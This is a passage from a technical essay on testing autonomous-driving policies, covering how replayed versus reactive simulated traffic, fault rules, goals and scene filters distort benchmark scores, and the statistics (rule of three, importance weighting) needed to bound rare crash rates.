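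DiffusionPlanner fell from 82.8 to 25.8. Distelzweig and colleagues see this as a sign that imitation fails in situations unlike the recordings. That may be right, but PDM, which doesn't use imitation, lost almost as many points (50 against 57). PDM's problem seems to be its small repertoire of manoeuvres. The rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026), which can change lanes and relax its rules when blocked, nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score on InterPlan.

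PPO's low score on val14 is likewise weak evidence about self-play or reinforcement learning in general. PPO was not trained to drive smoothly, and val14 awards points for smooth driving. Wu and colleagues outscored PDM on val14 using self-play with a much more detailed reward. *CaRL* (2025), a reinforcement learning planner trained on nuPlan, scored 90.6 with IDM traffic and 91.3 with log replay.

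InterPlan scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers use the 80 official scenes and others use the larger set. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds a third version, InterPlan-LongTail, and reports results on it separately.

### Cars that can't react

BehaviorBench also varies the traffic while keeping the scenes fixed. The table shows results on the interactive set. SMART, a model trained to copy recorded drivers, is used both as a planner and to control the traffic. A second self-play policy with an adjustable driving style controls the aggressive and cautious cars.

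| Other cars | PPO: score | PPO: at-fault collisions (%) | PDM: score | PDM: at-fault collisions (%) | SMART: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of PPO | 59.5 | 0.5 | 29.1 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9 | 34.0 | 0.6 | 34.9 |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 27.7 |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 21.5 |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 3.1 | 37.7 |

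PPO causes a collision in one scene in 200 when the other cars are copies of itself, and in more than one in five under log replay, so how safe it appears depends on the traffic used in the test. PPO beats PDM in every row, so the choice of traffic doesn't change their ranking here. It does change PPO's lead over SMART, which shrinks from 26 points to about 1.

Some collisions under log replay would not happen with a real driver in the other car. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it both travel at 12 m/s (43 km/h), 15 metres apart. The policy sees a pedestrian near the kerb and slows gently to 8 m/s over two seconds. The person who drove the ego vehicle in the recording didn't slow down there, so the replayed car behind keeps going at 12 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4 metres while the ego vehicle brakes and by another 4 metres in each second after that. The cars collide 4.75 seconds after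 the braking began.

Even a human driver who waited a second and a half before braking at a mild 1 m/s² would still have matched the ego vehicle's speed with 5 metres to spare. The policy did nothing dangerous, and slowing down near a pedestrian may well have been the better choice.

Under BehaviorBench's rules, the ego vehicle is not at fault for this kind of collision, but it still scores zero on the scene because any collision ends the episode before the vehicle reaches its goal. If the ego vehicle had been changing lanes when the other car hit it, it would also have been at fault.

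SMART, the most realistic traffic model in BehaviorBench, gives a rough estimate of how much replay exaggerates collisions. On a standard measure of realism, it scores 0.74 in the interactive scenes, compared with 0.67 for the IDM, 0.64 for PPO and 0.80 for the recordings. Among SMART cars, PPO causes collisions in 4.6% of scenes, so nearly four-fifths of its at-fault collisions under replay disappear when the other cars can respond roughly as people do. The 4.6% is still about nine times the rate among copies of PPO, so the policy does depend on behaviour that only its copies share. Sisask and colleagues found the same with their policy.

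More training didn't remove this dependence. Distelzweig and colleagues tested intermediate versions of the policy throughout its 100 billion training steps. The collision rate among copies of the policy stayed near zero, while the rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high, with no steady improvement. The gap was wider with a more detailed reward.

PPO collides least with the aggressive cars, which drive fast and assertively, much as it does, and more often with the slow, cautious ones. This suggests that it has more trouble with unfamiliar drivers than with dangerous ones. Cautious traffic may therefore be a harder test than aggressive traffic for a policy trained by self-play.

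Missing traffic lights probably add to the 21.2%. BehaviorBench doesn't yet simulate lights or stop signs, but the recorded drivers obeyed them. A policy can therefore enter a junction where its light was red in the recording and hit a replayed car that had a green one, and the collision will normally count as the policy's fault. The interactive set should contain many such junctions, since crossing paths carry the most weight in the interactivity measure. Sorting the collisions by place would show how many happened this way.

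Pedestrians and cyclists cause a similar problem even in tests with reactive cars. In nuPlan they always repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). A pedestrian who waited for the recorded car to pass may therefore step out in front of an ego vehicle that arrives two seconds later. BehaviorBench also replays pedestrians and cyclists, and it counts any contact with them as the ego vehicle's fault.

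### Cars that react instantly

The IDM computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed difference $\Delta v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

In BehaviorBench, the target speed $v_0$ is 15 m/s, the minimum gap $s_0$ is 1 m and the desired time gap $T$ is 1.5 s. The acceleration $a$ is 1 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate $b$ is 2 m/s². The formula does not model reaction time, distraction or errors in judging gaps.

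A reckless cut-in shows how this can flatter a policy. An IDM car drives at 15 m/s, and the ego vehicle pulls in 8 metres ahead of it at 8 m/s and stays at that speed. The IDM car closes the gap at 7 m/s, so the two would touch after 1.14 seconds. The driver in the UN Regulation's model needs 1.15 seconds before the car even starts to slow, so that driver crashes. For the IDM car, $s^*$ is about 61 metres, and the formula calls for braking at

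$$\left(\frac{60.6}{8}\right)^2 \approx 57\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

almost six times the acceleration of gravity. No real car can do that, and a simulator may cap the value. But even with a cap of 4 m/s², the IDM car loses the excess speed within about 6 metres because it starts braking at once. The test records a successful lane change. An alert human might have seen the ego vehicle drifting over and slowed in advance, but a policy shouldn't get credit for relying on that.

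The IDM can also make a policy look worse than it is, because it responds only to what is ahead in its own lane. Hallgarten and colleagues note that IDM cars ignore a vehicle in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge. In an example from *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an IDM car forces its way through a junction as though the ego vehicle weren't there, while the paper's more human-like traffic model yields. Reactive traffic of this kind therefore makes the test easier when the ego vehicle cuts in from the side and harder when it meets other cars at a merge or junction. The overall effect on a score depends on how many of each situation the test contains.

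A simple check of the test is to score the recorded human drive. On val14, Dauner and colleagues found that it scores 94 when the other cars are replayed too, but only 80 when they follow the IDM. PDM scored 93 and 92 in the same two settings. The recorded drive is a fixed path that can't adapt, so it loses marks whenever an IDM car turns up where no real car was. PDM's 12-point lead in IDM traffic therefore doesn't mean it drives that much better than the human. The drop from 94 to 80 measures how far IDM traffic departs from what happened on the road.

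Peng, Yao and colleagues replaced the IDM with a model trained to imitate human drivers. On a random selection of nuPlan scenes, the score of the recorded drive rose from 75.9 to 94.3. On the hard scenes selected for PDM's failures, two planners changed places:

| Planner, Test14-hard | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (imitates recorded drivers) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
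| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

They conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the IDM's simplicity, which is plausible, since PDM uses the IDM to draft its drives. But PlanTF may have benefited from the new traffic for a similar reason, because PlanTF and the model controlling that traffic both learned to behave like recorded drivers. The rise in the human score also calls for caution, because only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle follow the model, and the rest repeat their logs, which suits the recorded drive. The reversal is good evidence that IDM results can't be relied on alone, but weaker evidence that PlanTF is the better planner.

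How the other cars behave in a test can also affect whether a training method appears useful. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of logged drives without practising in a simulator. This method beat plain imitation when the other cars reacted, but not consistently under log replay.

These traffic models have no agreed alternative yet. A survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, notes that popular simulators still rely mostly on simple rules or replay. The rules reproduce the overall flow of traffic well, but not the differences between individual drivers. Until a better model becomes standard, testing with several models is the practical option, as BehaviorBench does. *Driving is a Game* (2025) also uses three kinds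 of traffic, one of them a version of SMART retrained on nuPlan.

### Fault, goals and filters

The rules for assigning blame matter because many studies report only at-fault collisions. BehaviorBench follows nuPlan's approach:

- A stationary ego vehicle is never at fault when another car hits it.
- An ego vehicle that runs into a stationary car, or closes in on a car ahead and hits it, is at fault.
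- If the contact comes from behind or from the side, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes, which means that it overlapped two lanes and was drifting sideways.

These rules are reasonable, but a policy can cause a collision without being counted at fault. A car that completes a reckless cut-in just before the impact is not at fault, because it is no longer changing lanes. A car that stops for no reason in the fast lane and is hit is not at fault either. Cornelisse and colleagues used a simpler rule, which counts the ego vehicle as at fault only when it hits something in front of it, so their at-fault rates aren't directly comparable with those in BehaviorBench.

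Reporting all collisions as well would solve much of this problem. A large gap between the two figures could mean that cars controlled by the traffic model hit cars that aren't at fault, or that the policy provokes collisions that the rules don't count as its fault.

Setting goals causes a less obvious problem. Waymo's clips don't include the drivers' intended destinations, so a test has to use a place the recorded driver reached as the goal. In BehaviorBench, the ego vehicle must get within 2 metres of the goal. Traffic lanes are usually more than 3 metres wide, so a car that draws level with the goal in the next lane fails. If the recorded driver changed lanes for no particular reason, the policy must change lanes too.

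The goal also sets a hidden minimum speed when the test ends with the recording. At a steady 50 km/h, a driver covers 125 metres in nine seconds. A policy that drives 5% slower ends 6 metres short and scores zero, although most passengers wouldn't notice the difference. This may partly explain PDM's low goal-reaching rate. In about 30% of the random scenes, PDM missed the goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. Distelzweig and colleagues don't say how many of those drives failed because time ran out, PDM was in the wrong lane, or it was in a collision it didn't cause.

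This kind of time limit makes the result hard to interpret for a policy trained on emergencies. The policy may brake too readily and arrive late, or it may drive sensibly but slightly slower than the human did, and both count as the same failure. Scoring each drive a second time with a few extra seconds would distinguish these cases, provided the other cars follow a model and don't run out of recorded movements.

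Filters determine which scenes enter the test. The 51 poor val14 scenes make up 4.6% of the set. Removing the 28 that Hallgarten and colleagues traced to simulation failures or dangerous IDM cars would reduce the share to 2.1%. Removing broken scenes is right in principle, but people tend to look for them among the scenes their own planner failed, which here would halve the failure rate without any improvement in the driving. A fair filter would apply the same checks to every scene before any planner runs.

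Other filters remove a whole type of situation. BehaviorBench excludes scenes from its interactive set if the goal is less than 10 metres away, and Abdelhamid discarded most of his highD scenarios for a similar reason. Such scenes are often dull, but they include cars waiting at a junction or in a queue, where the right decision is to stay put. These scenes would best reveal a policy that has learned to act when it should do nothing.

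*World Models as Adversaries* describes choosing scenes for InterPlan-LongTail that are dangerous but recoverable, and on which different planners get different results. This is a good way to compare planners, but the failure rate on the set does not directly indicate how often a planner would fail in ordinary driving, because the scenes that every planner passes or fails are missing.

### What a claim of transfer should report

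A claim that a policy trained on handcrafted scenarios also drives well in recorded traffic should come with at least the following:

- **Selection.** The source of the scenes, the rule for choosing them, and the number that each filter removed. If planner results played a part in the choice, the report should name the planner.
- **Two sets of scenes.** Separate scores for randomly drawn scenes and for difficult ones.
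- **Two kinds of traffic.** Results under log replay and with at least one reactive model that the policy did not meet in training. If the two disagree, someone should watch a sample of the collisions and note who could have avoided them.
- **Separate outcomes.** The shares of drives that ended at the goal, in an at-fault collision, in another collision, off the road or out of time, printed beside any combined score.
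- **Rules.** The definition of fault, the time limit, and the position and size of the goal.
- **Reference drivers.** The maintain baseline, a policy trained on recordings, and the recorded human drive, all in the same scenes with the same traffic. The human drive costs almost nothing to run. If it scores badly, the test needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about a policy.

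## What a pass on recorded traffic can prove: sample size and rare failures

A policy could drive all the recorded scenarios without a collision and still crash far more often than a human driver. Crashes are so rare per kilometre that even a bad driver would probably get through a few thousand short scenes without one.

### Zero failures in n scenarios

Let $f$ be the policy's true chance of failing in a scenario drawn at random from real traffic. If the scenarios are independent, the policy passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

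$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f) \approx -f$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*. One failure raises the numerator from 3.0 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

Human crash rates are measured per distance driven, so the comparison needs a scenario length. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes each cover less than 100 metres, but the next table assumes 100 metres.

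| Scenarios without a failure | Upper bound per scenario | Total distance | Crash rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5 km | one per 1.7 km |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 km | one per 33 km |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 500 km | one per 167 km |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 50,000 km | one per 17,000 km |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States, which is 1.18 per million km, or one per 847,000 km. Converting the report's other rates in the same way shows how far a policy would have to drive without a failure before the upper bound on its failure rate fell to the human rate.

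| Event | Per 100 million miles | Average distance between events | Failure-free distance needed | 100-metre scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, with an estimate for unreported ones | 382 | 421,000 km | 1.3 million km | 13 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 847,000 km | 2.5 million km | 25 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 2.1 million km | 6.3 million km | 63 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 148 million km | 442 million km | 4.4 billion |

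These rates are from 2013, but the death rate has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025.

A policy that crashed 100 times as often as human drivers would have a 94% chance of passing 5,000 of these scenarios without a crash. The full Waymo dataset has about 500,000 scenarios, and a perfect score on all of them would still be compatible with a crash rate 50 times that of human drivers. SAD-RL's test on highD had only 50 scenarios of at most 420 metres each, or 21 km in total, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a crash every 7 km.

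Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances for test drives on real roads. Driving day and night at 25 mph, 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover the distance needed to test the death rate. A simulator can cover such distances much faster, and Gigaflow simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days. But a test on recorded traffic also needs fresh recordings, and someone has to drive those kilometres to collect them.

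Collisions in a simulator include light contacts that nobody would report and errors in the simulation, so they aren't quite equivalent to reported crashes. In a test by Sisask and colleagues, recorded human drives had collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios, which would be one every 16 km if each scenario covered 100 metres. Part of any gap between a simulated crash rate and the human one therefore comes from how collisions are measured.

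### Scenarios from the same drive or site

The rule of three assumes independent scenarios, and a set of scenarios taken from recordings usually contains fewer independent ones than it has files. When one car follows another through the same highD recording, both have the same weather, the same road and most of the same surrounding vehicles. If a program makes each of them the ego vehicle in turn, it produces two nearly identical scenarios, and a policy that passes one will probably pass the other.

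A standard correction estimates the effective number of scenarios as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of scenarios per drive and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two scenarios from the same drive. Suppose 5,000 scenarios come from 100 drives, and the correlation is only 0.1. Then $n_{\text{eff}} = 5000/5.9 \approx 850$, and the upper bound rises from 0.06% to 0.35%.

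Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a perfect score, because there are no failures to compare. Resampling whole drives doesn't help, since every resample is also free of failures. A cautious researcher can count drives instead of scenarios. From 100 clean drives, they can infer that the policy would fail somewhere in at most about 3% of similar drives.

The highD recordings come from only six sites, which limits the conclusion further. If a policy's failures depended only on road layout, a pass at all six sites would count as only six observations. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be $1-0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$, so the policy could still fail at more than a third of German motorway sites.

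The test sites should also differ from the training sites, because a policy can learn the peculiarities of a place. In *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues compared two policies that steered from camera images and trained in the same six CARLA towns. One trained on clean images in a single type of weather, and the other on images with varied noise, blur and brightness in ten types of weather. The first learned faster, but the second drove better in a town and weather that were new to both. Testing in the training towns might have led to choosing the wrong policy.

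Training sites can also share a feature that nobody notices. In early experiments by the same team, both training towns had only double lines as road markings, and the resulting policy didn't respond to single lines in footage of real roads. Further tests in those two towns would not have revealed this failure.

### Variation between training runs

All these bounds apply to one finished policy. A claim about a training method, such as "training on handcrafted emergencies prepares a policy for recorded traffic", also has to allow for the random seed. With $S$ training runs tested on the same $n$ scenarios, the variance of the average score is roughly

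$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{n}.$$

Testing on more scenarios reduces the error from sampling scenarios but not the variation between training runs. In the TrafficGen experiment, policies trained on recordings had an average success rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across five seeds. The average therefore has a standard error of about 5 points from training alone, and a single run could easily have scored 50% or 70%. SAD-RL's results probably come from one run per training set, so even testing on a million recordings wouldn't have shown how well that training method usually works.

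The rule of three is invalid if the policy was chosen for its score on the same test. Suppose ten training runs each produce a policy that fails in 5% of scenarios. Each policy has about an 8% chance ($0.95^{50}$) of passing 50 scenarios without a failure. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one policy gets a perfect score is about 55%. If a researcher reported only that policy, it would appear unusually safe. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) warns that unprincipled selection of top results can mislead readers about performance and generalisation, as can differences in code and settings. Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing the policy on one set of scenarios and testing it on another.

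### Testing on emergencies and weighting the result

Since random recordings contain so few dangerous moments, it is tempting to test mostly on critical scenarios and correct for their true frequency afterwards. Let $p(c)$ be the probability of scenario $c$ in real traffic, $g(c)$ its probability in the test, and $y(c)$ the policy's chance of failing in it. Then

$$f = \sum_c p(c)\,y(c) = \sum_c g(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{g(c)}\,y(c) \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(c_i)}{g(c_i)}.$$

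In the last sum, $y_i$ is 1 if the policy failed in test $i$ and 0 otherwise. The sum uses *importance weighting*, so a failure in a situation that the test overrepresents by a factor of 500 counts as 1/500 of a failure.

For example, let critical situations make up 0.1% of real traffic and half of a test with 1,000 scenarios. A critical scenario has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary one has the weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the policy fails in 20 of the 500 critical scenarios and in none of the ordinary ones, the estimate is

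$$\frac{20 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.00004,$$

or one failure in 25,000 situations. The standard error is about 22% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 520,000 scenarios for the same precision.

This saving depends on the ordinary scenarios being safe. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary scenarios without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 0.6%, which is 150 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have added 0.2 percentage points, making the estimate about 50 times as large. This matters a great deal for policies trained on emergencies, because SAD-RL's policies failed needlessly in ordinary traffic. For such a policy, I'd want a large random test of ordinary driving before anyone weighted its results on emergencies.

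The weights also depend on real frequencies, which are often uncertain. If critical situations made up 0.3% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate in the example would be three times the estimate, and more test runs wouldn't reveal the error. Ding and colleagues explain that more simulation runs reduce sampling uncertainty, but only a better model of traffic reduces modelling uncertainty. Even a direct count can be imprecise. The 38 braking cases that Tenbrock and colleagues found in highD have a 95% interval from about 27 to 52, which doesn't account for the speed filter or the choice of sites.

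A test's estimate leaves out any case the test never generates, however dangerous that case is. Suppose one situation in 100,000 involves a driver on the wrong side of the road, and the policy always hits that driver. The true failure rate is then 0.00005, but a test without wrong-way drivers still gives 0.00004, and its standard error doesn't account for the missing fifth of failures.

### Traffic that learns when to attack

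In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance weighting to test vehicles in continuous traffic. They first built simulated drivers from large records of everyday driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each driver picks an acceleration or a lane change with probabilities based on those records. They could not use the simulator's usual drivers, which were designed to be unable to crash.

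A neural network then sets when one nearby car may make a dangerous move, and with what probability. The weight of a drive is the product, over all steps, of the natural probability of the car's behaviour divided by its test probability. If a driver would naturally cut in at some moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes the driver do so once in ten, a crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Multiplying hundreds of such ratios would make the weights vary widely, so the method changes behaviour only at critical moments, and the ratio is 1 at all other steps.

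The network's reward rises as the variance of the crash estimate falls. "Dense" means that the network learns only from critical moments, following Liu and Feng's argument about rare events. When the network trained on traffic it had generated itself, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. If the network never tried a move that leads to a crash, training missed that crash, and the network could even lower the apparent variance by leaving out crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous move 1% of the time.

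In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway, one driving program crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate in simulated natural traffic, which was 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives, measured directly over 234 million drives. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 accelerated tests, compared with 190 million ordinary tests, 2,100 times as many.

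The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated natural traffic. If the records lack some kind of driver, neither test will include one. The method also makes crashes more frequent only if its measure of criticality predicts them. A policy that crashes after braking for no reason on an empty road would presumably do so no more often than in ordinary testing.

*TeraSim* (2025) has the same general aim but tests a newer planner, the planning module of the open-source driving system Autoware Universe. About 6,000 test episodes gave a rate of 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one per 387 km, more than 2,000 times the human rate the paper cites. Crashes that frequent can be detected with little acceleration. Without a comparison with the same planner on real roads, it is unclear how much of the crash rate is due to the planner and how much to the simulated traffic.

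Accident records are an obvious source of cases missing from everyday logs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, train a network on human crash data and use it to steer simulated road users from normal driving into similar danger. They point out that a safer automated car meets fewer dangerous situations, so its own logs become less useful as a source of them. Their simulator can expose failures by switching to risky behaviour when it detects a risk. Because this switch doesn't follow natural probabilities, converting the failures into a crash rate would need a separate estimate of how often each situation occurs.

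### What reaches the road

Recorded tests usually give the policy the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A real car has to infer these from its sensors, and may detect a merging car late or not at all. At 100 km/h, a half-second delay in detection means the car travels another 14 metres before it can respond. The car may also respond to steering and braking differently from its simulated version, and the people around it react in ways that neither replay nor a simple traffic model reproduces.

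Feng and colleagues tested a real Lincoln running Autoware on a 4-km motorway loop and an urban track in Michigan, sending it the positions of virtual cars by radio. They reached their 30% precision after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 on the urban track, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The tests included real steering, tyres and brakes, but still bypassed the detection of other cars. To keep the number of tests manageable, the team also used simpler traffic models than in its main simulations, so the crash rates apply to that simplified traffic.

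The published tests of SAD-RL, CAT and COSTER all took place in simulation. Osiński and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and tested them on the road, but the training had no other traffic and therefore no emergencies involving it. The policies controlled only the steering of a full-size car, at 15 to 30 km/h, and a safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky. Nine policies made more than 400 drives on nine routes, four of which were also used in training. Each drive lasted 25 to 70 seconds, so the total distance was probably between 40 and 240 km.

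The first policy wobbled badly on the road. Further training with a penalty on large network weights and less random behaviour improved it considerably. Another fault came from the reward, which penalised distance from the lane centre. The points marking the centre floated above the road, so the policy learned to drive with its right wheels on a high kerb, which brought the car closer to those points.

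Osiński and colleagues also checked whether recordings could predict performance on the road. For seven of the policies, they compared the steering with a human driver's, frame by frame, on the same routes. Policies with smaller errors generally drove further without help, although the team calls the result statistically weak. Repeating this check with closed-loop scores on recorded scenarios would show directly how well those scores predict performance on the road.

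Measuring rare crashes on the road takes far more driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports about 271 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five American areas up to June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the complete system, including sensors, so the reduction can't be attributed to any one way of choosing training scenarios. The distance is also just short of the 442 million km that a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches the human death rate.
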